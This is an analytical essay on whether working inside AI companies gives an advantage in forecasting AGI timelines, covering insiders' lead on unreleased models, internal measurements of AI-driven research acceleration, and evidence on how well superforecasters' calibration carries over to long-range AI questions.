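In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck and Anders try to estimate the size of this advantage. Buck, an AI safety researcher who works outside the companies, guesses that a job at one would be as useful to him as a crystal ball showing him everything he would otherwise know 2.5 months from now. The company staff he has asked tend to give a similar figure, though he hasn't surveyed them properly.

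That figure may not carry over to AGI timelines. Buck talks to company researchers all the time and hears rumours, so an economist who reads only published work is probably further behind them than he is. But he is asking what would help him make AI safer, and the inside knowledge he values most is how companies train their models to behave well, which would do little to help a forecaster predict when AGI will arrive.

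### Level, growth and barriers

Forecasting AGI requires a view on how capable AI is now, how fast it is improving and whether anything will stop current methods from reaching AGI. Each kind of private evidence helps with only some of these questions.

| Private evidence | Mainly bears on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Present level | Staff can test what the models do before outsiders can |
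| Training experiments | Growth and barriers | Successes show a way to keep improving, and failures show where a method runs out |
| Scaling results | Growth and barriers | They show how much a model gains from more computing power or data |
| Compute plans | Growth | They limit how much training and experimenting a company can do |
| Measured speed-up of AI research by AI | Growth | If AI speeds up its own development, past trends are too slow a guide |

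Scaling results have sometimes given insiders an advantage. DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling laws describe how best to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a bigger model and more training data. According to Buck and Anders, people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew these laws before DeepMind published them, and knowing them would have helped outsiders predict AI progress.

Private results can also be discouraging. Buck thinks OpenAI staff learned long before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on multi-step tasks wouldn't be enough to produce massive gains. Companies have more reason to announce successes than failures, so outsiders probably hear about a larger share of the successes.

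Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that OpenAI recently published its internal figures for log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The figures cover pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. They barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved a great deal up to GPT-6.2, and again for the next internal model. Outsiders who suspected in 2025 that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled were largely right but couldn't check. They would have been wrong to conclude that progress had stopped, because later stages of training kept improving the models. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that this pattern is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on.

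Compute plans are less secret, since companies announce data centres and report their spending, but outsiders can still get them badly wrong. 80,000 Hours notes that some forecasts of training compute growth by superforecasters in the 2022 tournament have already proved false. Staff who had seen their company's budget might have avoided that mistake.

### How far ahead the unreleased models are

Lab staff can usually use a model for some time before the public can. They also know what it can do before outsiders find out. This lead in knowledge is often shorter than the lead in access, but it matters more for forecasting.

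Lab researchers used to know about major advances many months before outsiders did. Buck and Anders say that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before its release. OpenAI kept o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for about ten months.

In 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) used the model as an example of a widening gap between internal and public systems, because OpenAI wouldn't release it for months. Lab researchers had access to the model before outsiders did, but forecasters could learn from the announcement that AI could now do olympiad mathematics.

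Buck and Anders report that in 2026 Anthropic published evaluation results for Claude Mythos Preview about a month after it began using the model internally, though it had no plans to release the model. METR evaluated an early version in March and added it to its public chart in May. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found the model could work for at least 16 hours, about the most that METR's tasks could measure.

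In September OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts by the same model, still unreleased, and warned that those without computer-checked proofs could contain errors. Outsiders had a lot of evidence about the model before they could use it, but they don't know how long OpenAI's staff had been watching it solve problems.

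Outsiders sometimes have to infer when lab staff gained access to a model. Willison (2026) noticed that the median OpenAI researcher's spending on AI agents climbed from about $150 a day in July to roughly $600 by late August. His best guess is that staff had just gained access to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September, giving them a lead of five or six weeks over the public.

The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data in autumn 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) describes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. METR published its findings on 5 November, so staff had known about the oldest model for three or four months by then.

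The gap looks smaller when measured on a capability index. In the forum post *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay compared two of these models with public Anthropic models of the same date and found gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points. That is about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace of 29 points a year, or about six weeks at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds for the best public models on its own version of the index. dprkay suspects that the models in each pair are versions of the same underlying model, so these gaps probably understate Anthropic's full lead.

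These cases suggest that insiders now learn what a new model can do roughly one to four months before outsiders, compared with seven to ten months for GPT-4 and o1. Some models remain unknown to outsiders, and the estimate leaves them out. METR also found an unreleased Anthropic model dating from 2022.

Buck and Anders think competition has shortened the lead by pushing companies to release models quickly, but that the lead could grow again if one company pulled well ahead and no longer felt that pressure. Delaney and Acharya argue that a model good at AI research is worth keeping from competitors, which is another reason to expect the lead to grow.

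### What a lead is worth in years

An illustrative calculation shows how little a lead of this size moves a forecast. Suppose the best public model has a time horizon of 16 hours, meaning that it completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. The target is 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, and the horizon doubles every four months. The wait is then

4 × log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 13.5 months

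An insider who has used an unreleased model with a horizon of 32 hours would calculate

4 × log₂(167 / 32) ≈ 9.5 months

The insider's model is one doubling ahead, so the insider's forecast date is four months earlier. The difference would be the same for a target of a thousand hours or ten thousand.

A sceptic who puts the same target 20 years away must expect the horizon to double only once every 71 months or so. News of a 32-hour model should shock this sceptic, since it represents nearly six years of the progress they expected. But the company will probably publish the model's results within a few months, and then the sceptic will know as much about it as the insider did.

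This happened on a small scale in late 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the best score on a set of hard programming problems, and the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. An OpenAI employee who had tested the model could have known that a five-year forecast was about to fail, but before long everyone else could see it too. (The leap was also smaller than it looks, because GPT-5.2 solved five of 15 problems and earlier models had solved three between them.)

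Unreleased models are therefore a poor explanation for a years-long disagreement. Most of what company staff knew about their models in 2024 is now public. An outsider who knows all of it and still expects AGI around 2050 must disagree with the insiders about something else.

Evidence about the speed of AI progress can move a forecast date much further, because its effect is larger when the date is further away. If progress doubles in speed, a wait of 24 years becomes 12, provided the new speed lasts and no part of the wait is due to something else, such as the cost of running the system.

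Evidence about barriers can shift a forecast even more. A forecaster might give a 40% chance that current methods will produce AGI by 2035, and otherwise expect it after 2050. Their median is then after 2050. An insider starts from the same view, then sees a training result that is three times as likely if current methods are good enough than if they are not. The insider's odds go from 40:60 to 120:60, or a 67% chance, so a single, moderately strong result moves their median more than 15 years earlier, to before 2035.

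So private evidence could justify a gap of decades, but only if it concerned growth or barriers. Companies have recently published some of what they know about both.

### Anthropic's measurements

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside the companies. In September 2026 it published its R&D Automation Index, which uses Slack messages and other internal records to estimate how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Leading a task means completing most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously.

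However, the share of the work that Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast. The real figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the work it doesn't lead.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public report in August described a large speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". An unpublished version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. The main difference was that the public report ruled out a doubling more firmly.

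In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's capability index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that METR wouldn't rule out a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The article also says METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, again with a lot of uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

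The investigation is also the closest thing we have to an experiment on the value of private evidence, because it let capable, well-informed outsiders see what insiders see. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. If METR's estimate is about right, these outsiders clearly knew less than Anthropic's staff about the rate of growth. Zvi adds that people who saw only the public models could conclude that there was a single jump when Mythos appeared and no other change of pace. The newest internal models made that conclusion much harder to defend.

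Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included every developer's models. METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks, which might exaggerate the improvement, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano can explain much of the acceleration by faster growth in spending and other inputs. This needn't contradict METR, since a company can spend more on staff and experiments without its training runs growing any faster.

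METR found no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this, and its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks the trend is unlikely to stall because it sees no flattening so far. But outsiders can see that too, since Epoch AI's public index has risen in a straight line since September 2024. Neither finding would help much in judging whether current methods will stop yielding progress in the 2030s, as someone with a median of 2050 might believe.

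### OpenAI's measurements and a case for slower progress

OpenAI has published more figures than Anthropic, and they are more mixed. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. However, people had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

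OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports that between March and October the estimated success rate of the company's agents on real research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These gains make it hard to maintain, as the technology writer Ramez Naam did, that OpenAI's record on such tasks was flat. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved.

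Naam now makes a different argument. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview at the same success rate was four hours. The task lengths predicted from newer models' index scores are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and Naam says the gap is widening. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for a tenfold difference would still leave a gap of three or four times.

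OpenAI's four success rates allow a rough check on the trend. If the two groups of tasks take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and success falls along a logistic curve as tasks get longer, the time horizon at 50% success grew from about 50 minutes in March to about 2 hours 10 minutes in October. That is a doubling time of five months, slightly slower than the four months in the example above. At 80% success, the horizon grew from about 13 minutes to 16, a doubling time of about 19 months. This second estimate is only suggestive because it extrapolates far beyond the two groups of tasks, but it agrees with Naam. OpenAI's agents seem to be getting better at hard tasks much faster than they are becoming reliable.

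This matters for AGI because a system that replaces professionals must be dependable. It also shows that an insider needn't have a shorter timeline than an outsider. Someone who reads only benchmark results might expect AGI sooner than a researcher who corrects an agent's mistakes every day. OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's index isn't rising much faster than the public one either. iXBT reports that it has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 for the public index.

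### Learning from what insiders say

Outsiders can learn from an insider's forecast without seeing the evidence behind it. Suppose an insider and an outsider both began with a 40% chance of AGI by 2035, and the insider now says 67%. The outsider can infer that the insider saw evidence about three times as likely if AGI is coming by 2035 as if it is not. If the outsider trusts the insider's judgment of that evidence, the outsider can move to 67% too.

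It is hard for an outsider to know how likely the insider thought AGI was before seeing any private evidence. If the insider started at 60%, then the evidence was only about 1.3 times as likely if AGI is coming soon as if it isn't, and the outsider should go from 40% to 47%. Strong evidence and a high initial estimate can look the same to an outsider, and people who already expected AGI soon may have been keener to join an AI company. Asking more of the insider's colleagues doesn't help much either. If a hundred of them are reacting to the same training result, the outsider has still learned about only one result.

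Many outsiders had probably given too little weight to what insiders were saying. Anthropic had published estimates of at least 1.5 times and then 1.7 times before METR reported its figure. Zvi says that people with inside information had long been saying it implied short timelines, so he updated only slightly when METR confirmed what they had said. An outsider who had accepted Anthropic's published numbers would have been close to METR's figure without any special access.

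The public has to take METR's assessment on trust, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR is more credible than Anthropic in one respect, since it took no payment from the company and its staff had expected a smaller speed-up.

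An outsider who interprets insiders well enough may have the same expected accuracy as they do. The two would then be peers in Elga's sense, but not in Kelly's, because the outsider would still be unfamiliar with the insiders' evidence. Their equal accuracy would also depend on insiders continuing to speak openly.

### The view from one company

Most lab researchers have private evidence about only one company. Buck and Anders point out that, apart from rumours, staff learn about competitors when everyone else does, and that some companies restrict what their own employees can see. They estimate that a technical employee's knowledge of the company is more than halfway from a well-connected outsider's to the chief executive's. ChatGPT's success surprised even the people who built it, and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised employees of the American labs.

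The trend an insider sees also depends on which company they work for. Progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in speed by the company's own measure, but the speedup is 1.4 times when every developer is included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores indicated, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. A researcher at Anthropic who assumed the whole industry had sped up as much would probably be wrong.

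Good news from inside one company is better evidence about AGI timelines than bad news, because AGI arrives when the first company builds it. A researcher who knows that her own company is a year from AGI knows that AGI is at most about a year away, whatever other companies are doing. But if she knows that her company's main project has failed, another company may still succeed with a different method. Discouraging results are a good guide to the whole industry only when they concern a method that every company relies on.

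### Experience that nobody can publish

Some of what lab researchers know may be tacit, so they couldn't write it down even if their employer allowed it. Someone who has trained many models may have a sense of which ideas will work without being able to explain why. iXBT reports that OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than AI at choosing promising research directions, though one pretraining specialist doubted that this would last.

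Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explicitly claims that this kind of experience supports a forecast. He says that once OpenAI had trained a strong enough model, solutions to questions he and his colleagues had thought about for years began appearing one after another in a Slack thread. He calls this "deeply surreal" and says that living through it lets them extrapolate to a similarly sudden change in AI research. Outsiders can read the published proofs, but they have not had that experience.

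The experience may not make the extrapolation more reliable. A jump in mathematics, where a proof is either right or wrong, may not carry over to AI research, where testing an idea for training a model may take an expensive experiment. Having watched one sudden change could also make another seem more likely than it is.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff said the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence of how much faster the company was progressing, and had already warned in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that it is difficult to get calibrated answers to such surveys. The polls and METR's estimate of the company's speed-up could both be right. If staff worked 12 times as fast on 55% of what limits progress, and no faster on the rest, the company would progress about twice as fast. But someone who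 judged the overall speed-up by how much faster their own work felt would have overestimated it about sixfold.

Outsiders can also acquire some tacit knowledge by spending time inside a lab. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give embedded evaluators access comparable to its employees'. These evaluators could be the first outsiders to have the companies' private evidence, and their AGI forecasts would be worth comparing with everyone else's.

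### What surveys of lab staff would show

If private evidence mattered a lot, lab staff should give different AGI dates from people who are otherwise like them. We can't tell from LEAP's published figures whether they do, and the companies have polled their own staff about other things. OpenAI, for example, asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power, which suggests how useful the agents are now but not when AGI will arrive.

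Buck's estimate suggests how large a difference to expect. Between October 2022 and spring 2026, superforecasters' median moved from 2060 for "advanced AI" to 2047 for AGI, or about 13 years in 42 months. The definitions differ, so this is only a rough guide to how fast opinion moves. At that rate, knowing everything 2.5 months early would change a forecast by about nine months. The change could be in either direction, because nobody can say in advance whether the next few months of news will point to earlier or later AGI. If lab staff's forecasts vary as much as LEAP's, a survey of 20 of them would have no real chance of detecting such a small difference.

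Most AI company leaders' timelines differ from the median expert's by roughly 20 years, a gap that would be easy to detect. Private evidence could explain it only if the companies knew something important about growth or barriers that they haven't published. METR has seen more of Anthropic's data than any other outsider known to have looked. It reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. If Anthropic had strong evidence that AGI was only a few years away, its researchers would presumably have been less unsure.

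## How far superforecasters' calibration carries over to AGI

Superforecasters haven't used the labs' unreleased models, so if they forecast AGI as well as lab researchers do, it must be because they reason better from public information. There is strong evidence that they reason unusually well about political questions that resolve within a few months. The evidence about AI is weaker, and some of it goes against them.

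### What the tournaments measured

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the US intelligence community's research agency, started a competition among five university-based groups to forecast world events most accurately. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues report in *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* that their group, the Good Judgment Project, won by a wide margin every year.

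*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years of the tournament. Volunteers gave probabilities for 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 days at most, and forecasters could change their answers as often as they liked until a question closed.

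The first superforecasters were the 60 best performers from the first year, roughly the top 2%, whom the researchers put in five teams of 12. They easily beat every other group in the second year, when they should have slipped back towards the average if their earlier success had been luck. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports that superforecasters avoided this slide two years in a row, across hundreds of questions.

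The table gives average Brier scores in the second year, on questions open for at least a month. Mellers and colleagues add up the squared errors for both possible answers, so their scores run from 0 to 2. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.5.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
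| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters' scores were 38% lower (better) than those of trained teams in the first week and 56% lower in the last.

Part of the skill is starting from base rates, or how often similar things have happened before. In September 2011 the researchers asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of December. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the usual rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as time passed. With 20 days left, that rate implies a chance of only about 4%. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and trained teams scored worse on the question than untrained people working alone. The teams had probably used the right method, but a good method will sometimes score worse than a bad one on a single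 question.

Frequent updating is another part of superforecasters' calibration. They made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams and 1.4 for people working alone. Across the tournament, people who failed to update were often overconfident. When they declared an outcome certain in the first fifth of the period a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time.

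Superforecasters also use fine-grained probabilities, so they distinguish 1% from 4% where other people might call both "very unlikely". The Brier score barely rewards this, since rounding a true 4% chance to zero adds only 0.0016 to the expected squared error. The difference between 1% and 4% matters much more to a government deciding whether to prepare for AGI by 2030, because one forecast is four times the other.

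Calibration accounts for only some of superforecasters' advantage. Mellers and colleagues attribute much of it to resolution, the ability to give high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. Resolution usually requires knowing something about the subject. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) studied 743 participants and found that political knowledge, cognitive ability and open-mindedness were among the main predictors of accuracy. Political knowledge is little help in predicting whether an AI training method will keep working.

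The scores also reflect good teammates and a lot of effort. All the superforecasters in the second year worked in elite teams. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* reports that members of these teams were more likely than others to share news and question one another. The design can't separate the benefit of these teams from individual talent. A superforecaster who answers one AGI survey without a team may not forecast quite as well as the table suggests.

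### Why AGI is a harder question

Hadshar warns that there is limited evidence that superforecasters' advantage extends to technical fields like AI, to long-range forecasts or to events unlike those they have forecast before. Forecasting AGI involves all three. The superforecasters' median forecast for AGI is 2047, about 21 years away, or 75 times as long as the average tournament question stayed open.

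Base rates are much less helpful without close precedents. A standard rule for something that has never happened, due to the mathematician Laplace, is that after n years without it, the chance of seeing it within the next m years is

m / (n + m + 1)

Researchers founded AI as a field in 1956. If a forecaster counts the 70 years since then as years without AGI, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 24/95 chance, or about 25%, of AGI within 24 years, by 2050. But the forecaster could also start in 2012, when deep learning took off, on the grounds that earlier methods never had much chance of success. That leaves 14 years of failure and a chance of 24/39, or about 62%. The rule doesn't determine which year to start from. That choice depends on the technical question of how different today's methods are from the older ones.

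Updating also helps less with AGI, at least for anyone who needs an answer soon. Superforecasters did best in the last week of a question, when most of the evidence was available. A government making plans in 2026 needs the equivalent of their first-week forecast. They also did much better than everyone else in the first week, but most of those questions were due to resolve within months.

Forecasters also need feedback to improve, and other people need it to tell which forecasters are good. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise tournament organisers who can afford it to recruit thousands of people, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and pick the top 2%. They point out that this won't work if the questions take many years to resolve. AGI will arrive at most once, so nobody will build up a record of forecasting its arrival.

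*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) adds that tournament accuracy depends on questions with well-defined answers, which real problems often lack. LEAP defines AGI more precisely, in terms of jobs, tasks and costs, but superforecasters still have to predict how a future panel will apply the definition.

### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

Old forecasts are hard to use as evidence of how well people predict the distant future. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that many of them are too vague to score, and that a follow-up study the organization commissioned was also hard to learn from.

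The most useful test comes from Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups of professionals for the chance that each of about 20 countries would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last of these forecasts could be scored by 2022.

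Specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast proliferation clearly better than non-specialists, with an average squared error of 0.034 against 0.057. When specialists put the chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. On borders, specialists had no advantage. Their error was 0.097, against 0.092 for non-specialists.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) measures the same forecasts differently, by the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to an event that happens than to one that doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5.

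| Forecasts | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Proliferation, non-specialists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders, both groups (approximate) | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The specialists' lead over non-specialists on proliferation grew as the forecast period lengthened. This suggests that technical knowledge still matters at long range and that general forecasting skill doesn't replace it. However, the non-specialists were well-educated professionals working outside their own fields, and superforecasters might have matched the specialists.

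The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggests that expertise helps most when the causes of events are fairly regular, but not so regular that everyone can see them. Building a nuclear weapon, for example, requires certain materials, technology and political motives, while borders change for a much wider variety of reasons.

AGI looks more like nuclear proliferation in some ways, because it probably depends on a fairly short list of inputs, such as computing power, data, algorithms and money. But several countries had built nuclear weapons by 1988, so specialists knew which steps were needed. AI researchers have no finished AGI to study.

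The proliferation specialists were also better than non-specialists at telling likely proliferators from unlikely ones. In the 25-year forecasts, they gave Pakistan a 71% chance and Taiwan 1%, while non-specialists gave 51% and 7%. The two groups were almost equally well calibrated. But an AGI forecaster has only one event to consider and mostly has to say when it will happen, and the study provides much less evidence that specialists are better at that.

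One result is more encouraging for superforecasters. Tetlock and colleagues compared a simple average of people's forecasts with a more complex method designed to exploit differences in what forecasters know. The complex method did better at 5 and 10 years, but the simple average did slightly better at 25. This may be because specialised knowledge accounts for some of the disagreement at shorter range, while disagreement at 25 years is mostly noise. If so, people who make fewer random errors could have an advantage on distant questions even if they know less.

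These findings are all tentative. The study had 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. They had to answer in steps of 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and they see the study mainly as a starting point for better ones.

### Probabilities that fit together

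Long-range forecasters also need to keep their probabilities consistent over time. If an event has a 10% chance in every five-year period, independently, its chance over 25 years is

1 − (1 − 0.10)⁵ ≈ 41%

In Tetlock's data, most people who gave a five-year probability of 10% or more gave lower long-range probabilities than this formula implies. They seem to have stayed too close to their first number. The proliferation specialists came closest to the formula. The risk needn't be constant, as the formula assumes, but people should have a reason for thinking it changes.

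FRI accidentally tested this kind of consistency just after the XPT. It asked for the chance that world output would, in some year before 2100, exceed 115% of its previous annual peak. It also asked for the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, which it had defined as the same growth in output. The 2070 figure can't sensibly be higher, because it is for the same event with an earlier deadline. Hadshar reports these medians:

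| Group | Growth above 15% by 2100 | The same growth by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3% | 3.8% |
| All experts | 10% | 16% |
| AI specialists | 5% | 15% |

Every group gave inconsistent forecasts, but superforecasters were the least inconsistent. The specialists gave the event three times as high a probability when the question called it transformative AI as when it didn't. Superforecasters seem to have stayed somewhat careful with probabilities on an unfamiliar subject. This is some evidence of cognitive parity or better, though it doesn't show that 3% was a good estimate.

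### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

The XPT allows a more direct comparison because superforecasters and experts answered the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, covering AI, energy, and biological and nuclear weapons. Experts' scores are for questions in their own fields.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Among the 169 participants, the most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the differences weren't statistically significant. Both did much better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.

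They weren't equal on AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

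Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters underestimated it more every time. Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

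Superforecasters may expect slower progress in new technologies than specialists do, which could explain why they did better on hydrogen and worse on AI. If so, the groups' equal scores across all 38 questions are a poor reason to treat them as peers on AGI, because a different mix of questions would have put one group ahead.

Individual forecasters in both groups also did no better than two simple methods, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. The questions somewhat favored these methods, because many concerned slow-moving trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still no evidence that the median beat trend extrapolation. So an AGI forecaster who expects AI progress to depart sharply from its trend needs a reason specific to AI and shouldn't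 rely too heavily on a general reputation for accuracy.

The participants who did best on the short-range questions didn't agree about the long-range ones. Short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of the risks humanity faces by 2100. Good short-range forecasters could still turn out to be better at long-range forecasting, since the most accurate people may be among them even if they disagree as a group. But we can't yet use their records to choose between long-range views, and the long-range estimates were of risks, not the date of AGI.

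### Four surprises or one

The AI results clearly favour the experts. Their strength depends on how many separate mistakes the superforecasters made.

A likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence was on two different views. If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply the ratios in the table:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

A person who began with no preference between the superforecasters' view of AI progress and the experts' would then favour the experts' by 65 to 1, or about 98%. If the four outcomes count as a single observation of typical strength, the ratio is their geometric mean:

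65^(1/4) ≈ 2.8

The same person would then be only about 74% confident in the experts' view.

The smaller number is much closer to the truth, because language models improved quickly in general. Better mathematical reasoning raises scores on both MATH and the olympiad, and general improvements raise scores on all four tests. Someone who underestimated how fast companies would improve their models in 2023 was likely to be wrong about everything in the table.

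A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose AI progress is either fast or slow, and each of the four outcomes has a 70% chance if it is fast and a 2% chance if it is slow. Superforecasters think fast progress is 10% likely, and experts think it is 33% likely. Each outcome then has a probability of about 9% for superforecasters and 24% for experts, close to their actual averages of 9.7% and 24.6%.

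In this model, all four outcomes are very unlikely to happen together unless progress is fast. The superforecasters' probability that all four happen is therefore 0.10 × 0.7⁴, or 2.4%, and the experts' is 0.33 × 0.7⁴, or 7.9%. The ratio between them is about 3.3 to 1, whereas treating the outcomes as independent would give about 60 to 1. Ten more benchmarks of the same kind would hardly change the 3.3 to 1 ratio, because they would mostly provide more evidence that progress was fast.

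A ratio of about 3 to 1 is still a good reason to give AI specialists' 2022 forecasts of model progress somewhat more weight than superforecasters'. It is weaker evidence about AGI timelines, because someone can underestimate benchmark progress and still be right that AI will struggle with real jobs. It also doesn't show that the specialists will remain more accurate, since superforecasters know about their mistake and have had time to correct it.

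The next obvious test is whether Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the AI specialists 9%. If he does, the evidence will favour the specialists by 9 to 1, whereas if he doesn't, it will favour superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99 / 0.91). Someone who gives AGI a tiny chance each year will look well calibrated until the year it arrives.

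Tetlock and colleagues illustrate the same problem with nuclear war. Proliferation specialists thought it less likely than non-specialists did, and they scored better because no nuclear war happened between 1997 and 2007. If one had, they would have scored worse. For such questions, Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score, which gives a much heavier penalty for assigning a low probability to something that then happens.

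### Have superforecasters corrected the mistake?

People who update well should have learned from these surprises, and superforecasters have changed their views a lot. On the Technological Richter Scale, their rating of AI's impact rose 0.39 points between LEAP's Waves 1 and 8, almost twice the experts' rise of 0.20. In mid-2025, the largest group of superforecasters (38%) thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the decade", like credit cards. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that by spring 2026 the largest group (43%) chose "technology of the century", like electricity.

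This is less impressive given where each group started. Superforecasters moved from 7.50 to 7.89, which only caught them up with the experts' rating of 7.86 from nine months earlier, in mid-2025. The experts' rating could be too high, in which case following them would be a mistake.

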